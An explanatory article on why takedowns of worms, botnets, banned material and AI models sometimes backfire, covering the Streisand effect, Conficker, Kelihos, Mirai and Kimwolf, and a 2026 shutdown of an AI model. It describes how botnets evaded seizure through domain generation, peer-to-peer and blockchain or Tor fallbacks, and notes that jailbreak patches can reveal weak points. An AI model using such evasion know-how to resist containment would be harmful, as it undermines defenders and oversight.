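# When efforts to disable an AI system end up spreading it further

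## What counts as a takedown that backfires

Attempts to remove a computer worm, a leaked file or an artificial intelligence (AI) model from use sometimes leave more copies of it than there would otherwise have been. At other times they push people towards a close substitute. On 12 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic switched off its newest public model, Claude Fable 5, for every user, after the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. A day later the Beijing firm Zhipu AI launched a rival, GLM-5.2, which its founder promoted as fully open. Shen (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* that developers around the world were rethinking their dependence on American technology.

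Shen describes an opening for the competitor but doesn't say how many users switched. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so some of those who left may have come back. Judging whether the shutdown backfired requires separating several outcomes that people tend to lump together.

A takedown is any deliberate attempt to remove a system, file or service from use, such as a seizure, a deletion notice, a shutdown or a recall. Containment is the narrower task of keeping a system or its copies from reaching more machines or users. A takedown fails if the target ends up about as common as it would have been anyway. In a rebound, the target drops and then climbs back towards its earlier level. If police seize a website that sells attacks on other websites, and the owner reopens at a new address a month later, the owner has still lost a month of trade.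 Displacement occurs when users or operators move from the target to a substitute, and whether it does harm depends on the substitute. An intervention backfires only if the target becomes more widespread, or more harmful, than it would have been otherwise.

### The condition for backfire

The difficulty is that nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened "without the intervention". The number of copies before the takedown is a poor substitute. If a file was already spreading fast, the number of copies can rise even after a takedown that slowed it down. A program that people were already abandoning would have shrunk anyway.

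Whether a takedown counts as a backfire also depends on when its effects are measured. On 3 September 2022 the internet company Cloudflare stopped protecting Kiwi Farms, a forum associated with hate and harassment, from floods of hostile traffic. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) reports that searches for the forum then spiked sevenfold and that traffic to its six main domains doubled on 4 September. A measurement taken that day would have shown a backfire, but the surge fell sharply after a few days.

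A little algebra makes the comparison exact. Suppose that *C* copies are in circulation and that a takedown removes a share *r* of them. Let *n* be the number of new copies that people would have made in any case, and *i* the number of extra copies that they make only because of the takedown. The totals are then:

- without the takedown: *C* + *n*
- with the takedown: (1 − *r*)*C* + *n* + *i*

The *n* cancels, and the takedown backfires when

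*i* > *rC*

that is, when it causes more copies than it removes.

Suppose a takedown removes 900 of 1,000 copies, and 1,500 new downloads follow the publicity. If 400 of those would have happened anyway, the takedown caused the other 1,100, so *i* is 1,100. The takedown has backfired because *i* is greater than 900: there are now 1,600 copies, compared with 1,400 if nobody had acted. If there were only 1,000 new downloads, including the same 400, the total would be 1,100. The takedown would have helped, because that is 300 fewer copies than with no action. Comparing only the totals before and after would wrongly suggest a backfire, since 1,100 is more than the original 1,000.

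*rC* can never exceed *C*, so a takedown aimed at something hardly anyone has can remove only a few copies, and a handful of new ones is enough to make it backfire. Partial removal of something common has a similar weakness. If a deletion notice removes 50 of 1,000 copies, 51 new ones outweigh it. A takedown can also prevent copies that people would have made later, for instance by closing the only convenient place to download them. In that case *i*, which is a net figure, is negative, and the takedown reduces the number of copies by more than the removals alone.

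The inequality counts all copies equally, but they are seldom equal. Ten copies hardened against removal may do more damage than a hundred of the original. One copy on a busy site reaches more people than a thousand on idle disks. It also matters who holds the copies, because a few hundred skilled attackers with a dangerous tool are a bigger problem than a hundred thousand onlookers who will never run it.

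This counting problem also arises in research on social media. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier work on two communities that Reddit banned, one for racism and one for abuse of fat people. Members regrouped on Voat, a site with laxer rules. Such alternative sites tend to attract fewer newcomers and active users, but the people who moved became more toxic. A ban like this succeeds by headcount, but the paper leaves open whether a smaller, nastier group is an improvement.

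### What a copy of an AI model is

For an AI model, the copies to count are usually those of its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware and can also change it, for example by training it further to remove its safeguards.

Many commercial models run only on servers that the developer controls, and customers use them without receiving the weights. This is why Anthropic could disable Fable 5 everywhere on the day the order arrived. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, cannot do this. It can delete the original file, but the copies on other people's machines keep working, and *r* depends on what those people decide to do.

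Distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs, further complicates the count. A person who has collected enough of a model's answers can do this without seeing its weights. The imitation is usually worse than the original in some respects, but it may serve the same users for the same purposes. Because its weights are different, a search for copies of the original weights would not find it.

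### Five routes to backfire

A takedown can add copies, or make the surviving ones more harmful, in at least five ways:

- It draws attention, because a visible removal tells people that the target exists and that somebody thinks it worth suppressing.
- It moves copies out of reach, as happened in 2010 when, according to Jansen and Martin (2015), in *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire*, activists answered pressure on the leak site WikiLeaks by creating hundreds of mirrors, which are copies that someone other than the first host keeps.
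- The operator adapts, having learned from the takedown which weakness to remove from the next version.
- Those under attack lose restraint, either because they no longer have anything to protect by holding back or because they move somewhere with no rules.
- The fix reveals information, in the way that a patch against a jailbreak (an input that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent) can show attackers where to probe models that lack the patch.

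Most of the evidence on the last four routes comes from worms, criminal services and AI models. The attention route has been well known for two decades as the Streisand effect.

### The Streisand effect

In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued Kenneth Adelman for $50 million over a photograph that showed her house. It was one of more than 12,000 he had taken from a helicopter to track erosion along the whole California coast. According to Adelman's court filing, which Techdirt's *Twenty Years Ago Today* (2023) reproduces in part, people had downloaded the image six times in the three and a half months before Streisand served the complaint, and two of those downloads were by her lawyers. Within a month of the story reaching the news, people had downloaded it about 420,000 times. The court dismissed the suit and Streisand paid Adelman's legal fees.

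Jansen and Martin report the larger number as downloads, but the entry *Streisand effect* on the word-history site Wordorigins reports it as views, which are much weaker evidence of copying. Still, with *C* at six, seven extra copies would have been enough for a backfire, and the gap is so wide that no sensible guess about the counterfactual could close it.

Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology blog Techdirt, coined the term "Streisand effect" on 5 January 2005 while writing about a legal threat over a photograph of a urinal in a beach resort. The phenomenon is far older than the web. *Inhibition of Publication and Its Results*, a journal note of October 1877, describes a book in England that sold 500 copies before prosecutors brought an indictment against it and 125,000 afterwards. Jansen and Martin cite the Roman historian Tacitus, who remarked that readers hunted for the writings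 Nero had banned as long as it was dangerous to own them, and forgot them once it was safe.

A removal can also backfire without making anyone more curious about its target. On 29 September 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram on the mainland. Researchers treated the block as a natural experiment. They sampled 419,279 Instagram posts tagged with a mainland location, from the month before the block and the month after it, along with about 2.3 million tweets from the mainland, app-store rankings and page views of Chinese-language Wikipedia. For comparison, they used about 1.8 million tweets from Hong Kong, where the block did not apply.

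The average number of people in the sample who posted to Instagram on a given day fell from 6,368 to 3,376. But 53% carried on, which they could do only with a virtual private network (VPN), software that routes a connection through a computer abroad. One such app, VPN Express, rose from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China on 28 September to the sixth the next day. The researchers roughly estimate that between 8 and 16 million people got around the block.

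People who used a VPN to reach Instagram could also open every other blocked site. On the day of the block, the rate of new Twitter sign-ups on the mainland rose by more than 600%. Hong Kong saw no comparable rise, which is evidence against the protests themselves being the cause. Views of blocked Wikipedia pages rose by roughly 160,000, with gains for pages on older taboo subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, as well as on that week's events. Most of the new users had come for entertainment. Still, when the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in 2017, the number of Twitter users discussing his death who had joined in the week after the block was about three times what normal sign-up rates would predict.

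The block worked against Instagram but backfired against the larger aim of keeping people away from censored material, at least among those willing to install a VPN. The researchers call this a gateway effect and expect it where a block is sudden, no good substitute is available and evasion carries little risk of punishment. The data are imperfect, since people who attach a location to their posts are not a random sample of users and the Wikipedia figures include readers outside the mainland. But the same pattern appears in several independent kinds of data, and the timing is hard to explain in any other way.

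### How often it happens

None of this shows how often takedowns backfire. Cases become famous because they backfire, and Jansen and Martin point out that a collection of famous cases has no control group. They think the powerful party usually wins. Schools and employers regularly ban things without any backlash. Nicky Hager, an investigator in New Zealand, published a book about the Echelon surveillance programme in 1996, but it reached only a small circle of people who already worried about government spying. Most of the public knew nothing of the programme until Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. Even these examples understate how often suppression works, because the most successful suppression leaves no trace to study.

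Streisand's lawyers said they first asked Adelman only to remove her name from the website, and sued after he refused. Techdirt reports that they then tried to file the suit under seal but botched it. If either attempt had succeeded, the photograph would probably still be obscure.

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by starting from a list of removals, rather than a list of disasters, and comparing each target with similar ones that nobody removed. They typically use a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the targets over the same period. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the removals.

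In *Book Bans in American Libraries*, Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues (2025) measured how bans affected library loans in the United States. After a ban, circulation of the banned books rose by 12% relative to comparable titles, and it rose by 11.2% even in states without bans. Lesser-known authors accounted for the whole increase, and books that got a lot of attention on Twitter gained more than those that did not. This is decent evidence of a Streisand effect, though a far smaller one than the anecdotes suggest. The study covers only the 25 most-banned titles, each banned more than five times, so it excludes books that a single school district quietly removed.

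Bans on people seem to reduce attention to them rather than increase it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied 165 bans and suspensions of 101 influencers on social media, using influencers who were banned later as the comparison group. They tracked Google searches and Wikipedia page views, which capture interest in a person even after they move to another platform. After twelve months, attention was down by 63% on Google and 43% on Wikipedia. Attention fell even though the sample, drawn from news stories shared on Reddit, leans towards widely publicized removals, the kind that ought to produce a Streisand effect.

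The inequality suggests one reason for the difference. A school district that bans a book removes a tiny fraction of the copies in the country, while news of the ban can travel nationwide. Anyone who becomes curious can still buy the book or find it in another library. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues caution that their result may not carry over to a federal ban. A large platform that bans an influencer cuts off a main channel to the audience, so *r* is high, and curiosity has to make up for a much bigger loss. Obscurity does not explain the difference, because it had opposite effects in the two studies. Little-known authors gained most from a ban, whereas the third of influencers who drew the most public attention were harmed less, with an effect roughly 60% smaller than for the rest.

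## Counter-worms and botnet takedowns, 2003 to 2016

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone's help, whereas a banned book spreads only when people choose to buy or lend it. Removing copies of a worm therefore does little good unless it happens faster than the copying. One way to keep up is to make the program that removes the worm spread by itself too.

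### Fighting code with code

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched the month before. About a week later a second worm, Welchia, began spreading through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, and restarted the machine. Its author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

Welchia removed Blaster from many computers, but it also congested the networks it travelled through. It looked for new machines by pinging long runs of addresses, which means sending each one a short message to see whether anything responds. This traffic disrupted ordinary work inside large organisations, and administrators then had to remove Welchia too.

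A self-spreading cure can hardly avoid generating heavy traffic, because it has no list of vulnerable machines and has to probe addresses until it finds one. Suppose one address in 1,000 belongs to a vulnerable machine. Finding each one then takes about 1,000 probes. Once half of the vulnerable machines have been patched, finding another takes about 2,000 probes, and far more machines are sending them. Traffic is therefore heaviest when the fewest machines remain to be fixed. The cure's author can't simply slow it down, because it has to reach machines before the original worm does.

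A counter-worm also restarts computers at times their owners did not choose, and if its patch conflicts with other software, the worm breaks that software wherever it spreads. The worm's author has no reliable way to recall it. Still, Welchia did not backfire in the strict sense, since it left fewer copies of Blaster and the harm came from Welchia itself.

### How a botnet finds its command server

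Defenders can avoid these problems by leaving infected machines alone and cutting them off from whoever controls them. This works only against malware (malicious software) that depends on commands from an operator. The machines in a botnet, known as bots, run this kind of malware, and they send spam, steal passwords or flood a website with traffic only when an operator commands them to.

In the simplest design, the malware contains the numerical internet address of its command server. Anyone who seizes that server, or persuades the hosting company to disconnect it, cuts the operator off from the whole botnet. Operators therefore prefer to use a domain name. Each bot looks up the name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, to get the server's current address. If the server goes offline, the operator rents another and updates the directory, and the bots find the new server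 the next time they look up the name.

Defenders responded by targeting the domain names. A registry, the organisation that runs an ending such as .com, can cancel a name or point it at a sinkhole. A sinkhole is a server controlled by the defenders that records the machines that connect to it and sends them no commands.

Some operators then turned to domain generation algorithms, which malware uses to calculate a new list of domain names every day, usually from the date. The operator runs the same calculation, registers one of the names in advance and waits for the bots to connect. Researchers who analyze the malware can predict the list too, but if the algorithm produces *N* names a day, defenders have to block all *N* each day, under every top-level domain, while the operator needs only one. Other operators adopted peer-to-peer designs, in which bots pass instructions to one another and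 no single server or domain is essential.

Blocking generated domain names proved too expensive to sustain in late 2008. Srizbi, then one of the largest spam botnets, lost its command servers when the hosting company McColo went offline. The security firm FireEye began registering the names that the bots would try next. According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, this worked for about two weeks, until FireEye could no longer afford it. The botnet then rebounded as its operators regained control.

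### Conficker

The same contest resumed on a larger scale in 2008. On 23 October Microsoft released an urgent patch for another Windows flaw. Conficker, a worm that exploited the flaw, appeared on 21 November, and in January 2009 about 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch. Researchers labelled the worm's versions with letters, but did not always give the same version the same letter.

| Version | First seen | Names generated per day | Endings used |
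|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | 250 | 5 |
| B | 29 December 2008 | 250 | 8 |
| C | Late February 2009 | 50,000 from 1 April | About 110 |
| E | 7 April 2009 | None; peer-to-peer updates | None |

Version B of Conficker also spread through USB sticks and through shared folders with weak passwords. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) gives a chronology of the response from inside ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system. At first a small company, Support Intelligence, registered 500 of the worm's domain names a day, largely at its own expense. On 28 January 2009 it asked ICANN for financial relief. At a meeting in Atlanta on 3 February, the registries behind .com and several other endings agreed to block the names themselves. On 12 February Microsoft announced the coalition, which became the Conficker Working Group, and offered $250,000 for information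 leading to the conviction of the worm's creators.

Version C appeared within weeks. It raised the number of daily domain names 200-fold and spread them across the registries of over a hundred countries and organisations. It also let infected machines update one another directly. Researchers at SRI International, whom Piscitello quotes, called version C "a direct retort" to the blocking.

The group had less than a month before the new algorithm started. ICANN's staff contacted the registries one by one, while the group compiled what Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) calls "go packs" of information for internet service providers. Some national registries refused to block anything without a court order. Piscitello concludes that blocking names in advance "does not scale", since the worm's author can lengthen the list far more easily than the registries can block it.

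The arithmetic was slightly kinder to the defenders than the figure of 50,000 suggests. A machine with version A or B tried all 250 of its names, so one missed name could reach every such machine that was online. A machine with version C tried only 500 of its 50,000. If it picked them at random, one missed name would reach about 1% of machines that day, and *k* missed names would reach a share of

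1 − 0.99*ᵏ*

The operator would therefore need about 100 unblocked names to reach 63% of the machines in a day. The peer-to-peer channel weakened this defence, because a machine that received an update could pass it on. According to The Rendon Group, some members of the working group suspected that the 50,000 names were a decoy, meant to exhaust them while updates spread through the peer-to-peer channel.

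The blocking worked for most of the botnet. Two small errors in March 2009 let the botnet's author reach part of it and update nearly a million machines to version C. In April some of these received version E, which installed a spam program and fake antivirus software priced at $50 to $100. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people bought the fake software. In 2011 police in several countries arrested people connected with the $72 million fraud.

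Conficker is good evidence that a takedown can make its target harder to stop, since both the timing and the design of version C point to the blocking as the cause. But the number of internet addresses showing this hardened version fell from over a million in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in early December. Without the blocking, the worm's author would probably have controlled every infected machine, including the five to thirteen million that still had version A or B a year after the worm appeared. Compared with that outcome, the intervention did not backfire, even though it led the author to adapt the worm.

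### Six years of cleaning up

The number of machines infected with Conficker kept rising after defenders took over the domain names its operator used to control it. Asghari and colleagues found that infections peaked in most countries around the end of 2010, almost two years later. The worm needed no orders to copy itself, so it kept spreading without its operator until it ran short of vulnerable machines. Comparing infections before and after the takedown would therefore wrongly suggest that the takedown had backfired.

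The researchers used sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014 to compare 62 countries. Many providers change their customers' internet addresses, in Germany typically every 24 hours, so a weekly count of addresses would record the same German computer several times. The researchers therefore counted addresses by the hour, then divided each country's count by its number of broadband subscribers.

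After the peak, the decline in each country closely followed an exponential curve:

bots(*t*) = *H*e^(−*γ*(*t* − *t*ₚ))

Here *H* is the number of bots at the peak, *t*ₚ is the week of the peak and *γ* is the weekly rate of decline. The median *γ* was 0.009, so the botnet shrank by 37% a year and took about a year and a half to halve. The decline ranged from 23% a year in the slowest countries to more than 50% in the fastest.

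Several countries, including Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, had set up national centres to help internet providers find infected customers and clean their machines. The rate of decline in infections did not differ significantly between countries with and without centres (*p* = 0.54), but so few countries had them that the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit. General conditions mattered much more. Countries' levels of computer development and use of unlicensed software together explained 78% of the variation in peak infection, after adjustment for how many people used the vulnerable versions of Windows.

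Nearly a million machines still had Conficker six years after defenders cut it off from its operators. The success of the takedown may be one reason the clean-up was slow. Internet providers pay to contact customers, and Asghari and colleagues suggest that some may have considered a botnet without an operator too harmless to justify the expense. But the infected machines were still vulnerable to other malware. About 15% of the addresses in the sinkhole of GameoverZeus, a newer criminal botnet, also appeared in Conficker's, though changing addresses may inflate that overlap, and a day-by-day comparison gave 6%.

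### What takedowns missed

Defenders knew which Conficker domains to block because they had reverse-engineered the algorithm that generated them. More often, they work from a list that investigators have assembled by hand, and they can't easily tell whether it is complete. In *Beheading Hydras*, Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues (2013) built a system called rza to check such lists before or after a takedown.

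The system begins with the domains named in a court order. It uses historical DNS lookups from a large North American internet provider to find which addresses those domains pointed to in the week before the takedown, and which other domains pointed to the same addresses. An operator's domains tend to share servers because domains cost less than servers. The system discards popular websites, then marks the domains that known malware has contacted and those with a poor reputation score.

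It also runs malware samples while making their command servers appear to be gone. Each sample runs once for a set time and again for twice as long. If a sample tries the same names throughout, it has no backup. If it tries a few extra names and stops, it has a fixed reserve list. If it keeps trying new contacts in the longer run, it either generates names or searches for other bots. This method correctly identified the backup plans of 97% of the samples the team used to develop it.

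The researchers judged three takedowns led by Microsoft using what they call the takedown improvement ratio. They took the median number of daily lookups for the suspicious domains over 14 days and divided it by the median for the domains that the defenders had seized. A ratio above 1 suggests that the takedown missed active parts of the botnet.

- **Kelihos, September 2011.** For domains linked to known malware the ratio was 0.91, so the takedown had reached almost everything that investigators could have expected to find. But samples of the malware contained a peer-to-peer backup, and new variants soon appeared.
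- **Zeus, March 2012.** For malware-linked domains the ratio was 0.98. For domains with a poor reputation it was 3.9, or 2.2 after counting extra domains that Microsoft had seized without naming them in the court order. The operation also disrupted a sinkhole that another organisation was already running.
- **3322.org, September 2012.** Microsoft took over the name service for all addresses ending in 3322.org, which criminals had used heavily. The ratio for malware-linked domains was 13.8, and for those with a poor reputation it was 19.

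Microsoft's action against 3322.org may have backfired on a small scale. The arrangement gave professional-grade name service to the domains that Microsoft did not sinkhole, many of which were probably malicious. Nadji and colleagues don't measure whether the operators benefited.

The ratio has limits as a test of success. Lookups are only a rough guide to the number of infected machines, and a bad reputation doesn't prove that a domain belongs to a particular botnet. A two-week window also reveals how complete a takedown was on the day, not whether it lasted. Kelihos scored well and still returned, which is why the researchers' decision procedure depends on the malware's backup plan as well as the list of domains:

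| What the malware does when cut off | What defenders should do |
|---|---|
| Retries the same names or addresses | Seize the known domains |
| Tries a limited set of new ones | Add them to the list and repeat the analysis |
| Generates names without limit | Work out the algorithm, secure the registries' cooperation, then seize |
| Searches for other bots | Disrupt the peer-to-peer network, then seize |

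A human still has to decide how many domains to seize. The cautious option covers domains with a poor reputation and those that the malware contacted in tests. The "nuclear" option covers every domain that shared a server with the botnet. In the 3322.org case, the nuclear option would have affected up to 21 million more lookups a day than the actual takedown did, many of them legitimate.

In April 2013 the team applied the procedure to 45 active botnets. Twenty-five had no backup and 17 had only a fixed reserve list. Another two generated domain names, and one used a peer-to-peer network. The team concluded that defenders could probably disable 42 of the 45 through domain names alone.

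This forecast covers malware as it stood that month, but an operator who survives a takedown can add a backup to the next version. Actual takedowns had a poorer record. USENIX's *Revisiting Takedowns* (2014), the announcement for a conference session Antonakakis led that year, described only a handful of takedowns as clear operational successes.

### Botnets that came back

The Kelihos botnet shows that a partial takedown may achieve little. A coalition of companies later used sinkholes to take control of its successor, Kelihos.B. A strikingly similar network replaced it in less than a day, according to Dark Reading's *Botnet Takedowns Spur Debate Over Effectiveness, Ethics* (2013). Security firms argued over whether this was the same botnet or a new one, but the distinction mattered little to the victims because the operators were still free and able to infect more machines. Nothing suggests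 that the new network was larger than the old one would have been, so Kelihos.B is a case of rebound.

Brian Foster, the chief technology officer of the security company Damballa, thought such failures were typical. He complained that takedowns were haphazard, overlooked backup channels and seldom led to arrests. Richard Boscovich of Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit conceded that it was not yet clear whether takedowns had reduced the number of botnets. He still thought they were worthwhile because they led to the cleaning of infected computers, raised public awareness and built working relationships between companies and police. Those benefits are real, but they are hard to weigh against the harm of showing botnet operators which weaknesses to fix.

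Many people regard the McColo shutdown as a success, but even that judgment depends on whether they measure total spam or the activity of particular botnets. Spam fell by about two-thirds and then, according to Nadji and colleagues, returned to normal as botnets moved to other hosts. FireEye told Dark Reading that the decrease was permanent and that the affected botnets no longer sent any spam. The firm may be right about those botnets, but their disappearance would not have kept total spam down if other botnets replaced them.

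### Did any botnet grow because of a takedown?

*Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) followed three malware operations that police and security companies targeted in late 2015. The security firm Symantec supplied records of downloads on the computers of 12 million customers. The researchers examined 81.5 million downloads, taken from one day a week between 1 October 2015 and 29 September 2016, and tracked the files, the servers that delivered them and the other malware involved.

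Dridex stole banking details. Police arrested one of its operators in August 2015, and British authorities ran a sinkhole operation soon afterwards. An international sinkhole operation followed from 9 October to 8 December. Dridex used more and more servers and domains throughout that period, and it kept growing until about the end of February 2016. At its height it used servers in up to 35 countries. Its use of servers rose markedly in the United States and less so in Britain, although those two countries were leading the action against it. Dridex also began to install other criminals' malware, including rival banking programs.

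Ife and colleagues describe Dridex's growth during the takedown as consistent with defiance, a criminology term for offenders stepping up their activity in retaliation against a measure they consider unjust. They do not claim that the takedown caused the growth. The sinkhole may have targeted command servers while other machines handled delivery. The operators had ample warning and may have expanded in anticipation, or they may have been replacing servers they had lost. The records also begin after the first arrest and the first sinkhole, so they contain no undisturbed period for comparison.

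Dorkbot, which spread through USB sticks, social networks and other routes, mostly continued as before despite a sinkhole and seizure operation around 3 December 2015. The operation sharply reduced its server activity, but only briefly, and the total number of downloads hardly changed. Dorkbot kept moving from one main server to another, but it had begun doing so before the takedown, so the move is poor evidence that the takedown displaced its activity.

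Upatre is the clearest case of adaptation among the three. It installed other malware, mainly a banking program called Dyre. Russian police arrested Dyre's operators in Moscow around 18 November 2015, and Upatre's downloads and server activity fell quickly over the following weeks. In April 2016, Upatre's delivery switched from email services to a file-hosting site and to what looked like algorithmically generated domain names ending in .ru. The researchers counted 139 of these names on a single day. They interpret the switch as displacement to new delivery methods, although it came five months after the arrests. It made Upatre harder to block, but the number of server addresses in use continued to fall, so by that measure Upatre had not become more widespread.

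### Takedowns that held

Two American operations in 2011 had much more lasting results, as neither of the botnets they targeted returned. Rustock had at one point sent nearly half of the world's spam. On 16 March, US Marshals seized its servers from five hosting companies in seven cities, while Microsoft blocked the internet addresses that controlled it. On 13 April, the FBI seized the servers of Coreflood, which stole banking credentials, and replaced them with servers that instructed the malware to disable itself. Rashid (2011) described both operations in *Botnet Takedowns* that April, too early to judge whether the results would last.

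In both cases the authorities took physical control of the command servers instead of working through a list of domain names. With Coreflood they could also send the bots commands, because the bots accepted commands from the replacement servers. The Conficker Working Group could block commands from Conficker's author but could not send its own, even to the millions of machines that connected to its sinkholes every day, because Conficker accepted only code that carried its author's cryptographic signature.

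Broader evidence for seizure comes from a 2015 study by Benjamin Edwards and others, which Ife and colleagues summarise. The study modelled the amount of spam leaving individual internet providers before and after a series of takedowns. Most takedowns had minimal effect after six weeks, and those that included a seizure had the most lasting results. This may be partly because a botnet that depends on a few servers is easier both to seize and to disable. Dorkbot, whose servers were spread across several continents, survived an operation that included seizures.

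A takedown can even reduce activity beyond its target. Shortly after the seizure of Rustock, the command servers of a related botnet, Harnig, stopped responding although nobody had seized them, apparently because its operators were scared. But another botnet, Swizzor, stopped distributing new malware in February 2011 for no known reason. If someone had tried to take it down that January, they would probably have claimed success.

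Seizing servers achieves less when many people can run the same malware. In October 2010, Dutch police seized 143 of the servers behind the Bredolab botnet, and its operator was arrested. Researchers kept finding new samples because Bredolab was for sale as a kit, so other criminals could build their own networks. Rashid reports the same problem with Zeus, another kit. Closing one Zeus botnet did not stop the customers running the others. In 2016, the release of the source code for Mirai, a botnet of cameras and routers, removed even the need to buy a kit.

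## Takedowns of criminal services, 2016 to 2026

Some criminals rent out attacks from machines they have already infected, so their customers don't need their own botnet or kit. When police shut down one of these sellers, the customers look for another and rivals compete to serve them. The seller's code may also survive, as Mirai's did.

### How Mirai's code became public

Mirai scanned the internet for cameras, routers and video recorders that still had their factory passwords. Its operators used the infected devices for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working. In September 2016 the journalist Brian Krebs exposed vDOS, a service that sold such attacks, and police arrested two men in Israel within hours. Mirai then attacked Krebs's website with traffic that reached 620 gigabits per second and seems to have come from about 145,000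 devices, according to *Mirai DDoS Trojan behind KrebsOnSecurity attack; code made public by author* (Pascu, 2016).

On 30 September a user called Anna-senpai posted Mirai's source code on Hack Forums, a large English-language hacking site. KrebsOnSecurity (2016) predicted that many new botnets would follow.

In the post, Anna-senpai said that he had made his money, that too many people were now watching this kind of device, and that it was time to get out. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, suggest that he feared arrest and wanted an excuse for having the code, since possession proves little once anyone can download it. He could have had both motives, but the first is a criminal's public statement about himself and the second is an inference.

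Mirai infections peaked at 600,000 at the end of November 2016, two months after the release, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. Around the time of the peak, a variant that attacked home routers through a different flaw caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom. The release probably contributed to the peak, but eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* notes that several variants existed before the release.

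Nobody has a reliable count of the variants that followed. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* found 48 different password lists, which roughly indicate the number of versions because people who adapted the code often changed the list. But one operator could use several lists or share a list with another operator, so *Tracking Mirai variants* (2018) also sorted samples by their configuration and attack methods. Counting names is also unreliable. According to SecurityWeek, the security company Fortinet concluded that a single author was behind the botnets Wicked, Sora, Owari and Omni.

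Three men who wrote and used Mirai received five years' probation in September 2018, a light sentence given because they had helped with other investigations. By then the code was public and could not be withdrawn. If fear of arrest did prompt its release, the investigation made Mirai much harder to eliminate before anyone had seized anything. It is less clear whether the release increased the total number of attacks in the long run, because other malware for the same kinds of devices, such as Gafgyt, was already circulating, and the new operators competed for a limited number of badly secured machines.

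### Aisuru and Kimwolf

Botnets descended from Mirai were still setting records ten years later. Aisuru appeared in the second half of 2024, and in October 2025 its operators used it to launch a variant called Kimwolf. Aisuru, Kimwolf and a third botnet, JackSkid, all descend from Mirai, according to Security Boulevard's *DOJ Disrupts Botnets, But DDoS Threats Remain, Security Pros Warn* (2026).

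Most earlier botnets of this kind could infect only devices directly reachable from the internet. Kimwolf got behind home routers by misusing residential proxy services, which route customers' traffic through other people's home connections. From inside a home network, it scanned for Android TV boxes whose makers had left a debugging tool accessible without a password.

On 2 January 2026 the security firm Synthient published the weakness that Kimwolf was exploiting. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that this slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but that the operators of several other botnets then copied its method and competed for the same devices. They may have learned the method from the disclosure or by taking apart a sample of the malware. No published count shows whether the number of infected devices rose or fell because of the disclosure.

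Takedowns changed Kimwolf's design as well. Defenders twice disrupted its command domains in December 2025. On 3 February 2026, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a seventh version with several ways of reaching a command server. It first checks the Ethereum Name Service, a directory on a blockchain copied across thousands of computers, so a court has no registry it could order to cancel a name. The malware tries five public gateways to this directory in random order. If the lookup fails, it uses a fixed address on Tor, a network that hides servers' locations.

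Unit 42's *Kimwolf v7* (2026) describes the Tor backup as a direct response to the December takedowns. The researchers traced 22 servers that shared a cryptographic key, and the operators had added all of them between 18 December and 31 January, which fits that account. As with Conficker, the takedowns appear to have led to a hardier version. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* (2026) says it is unclear whether the original developers or newcomers made this version.

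On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets: Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and the smaller Mossad. Together the four had infected more than three million devices and launched hundreds of thousands of attacks, some of about 30 terabits per second. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), investigators seized domains and virtual servers while police in Canada and Germany targeted the people who ran the botnets.

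The day before the seizures, researchers at Nokia Deepfield described another Mirai-based botnet that had already infected tens of thousands of Android TV boxes and was deleting rival malware from them. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026) presents it as part of a cycle in which one operator expands when another falls. The seizures can't have created this botnet, but they may have helped it by removing competitors, which would be displacement.

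Cloudflare's figures could support almost any conclusion about the March operation. The company blocked 219 attacks of more than one terabit per second in the last quarter of 2025 and 130 in the first quarter of 2026. The number rose to 805 in the second quarter, as SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare says 1 Tbps DDoS attacks grew sixfold in the second quarter* (2026) reported, and fell to 251 in the third.

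Cloudflare doesn't attribute the 805 attacks to particular botnets, so the totals can't show what effect the seizures had. Comparing the quarters before and after the seizures suggests that they backfired badly. Cloudflare (2026) instead suggests that the fall in the third quarter may be a result of the seizures, but a takedown should have its greatest effect in the weeks just after it, when the count was highest. Other events could also have affected the count. In its report on the first half of the year, Cloudflare (2026) links a decline after April to a 21-country operation that targeted more than 75,000 customers of DDoS services and took down 53 domains. Canadian police arrested an alleged operator of Kimwolf on 20 May, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). The war in Iran and the football World Cup also gave attackers new targets.

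Small attacks became more common while the largest ones declined. Cloudflare blocked 18.2 million attacks on networks in the third quarter of 2026, about three times as many as a year earlier, and 98% of them were below one gigabit per second. Cloudflare considers short, frequent attacks like these typical of booters, websites that sell DDoS attacks to the public.

### What happened when police seized the booters

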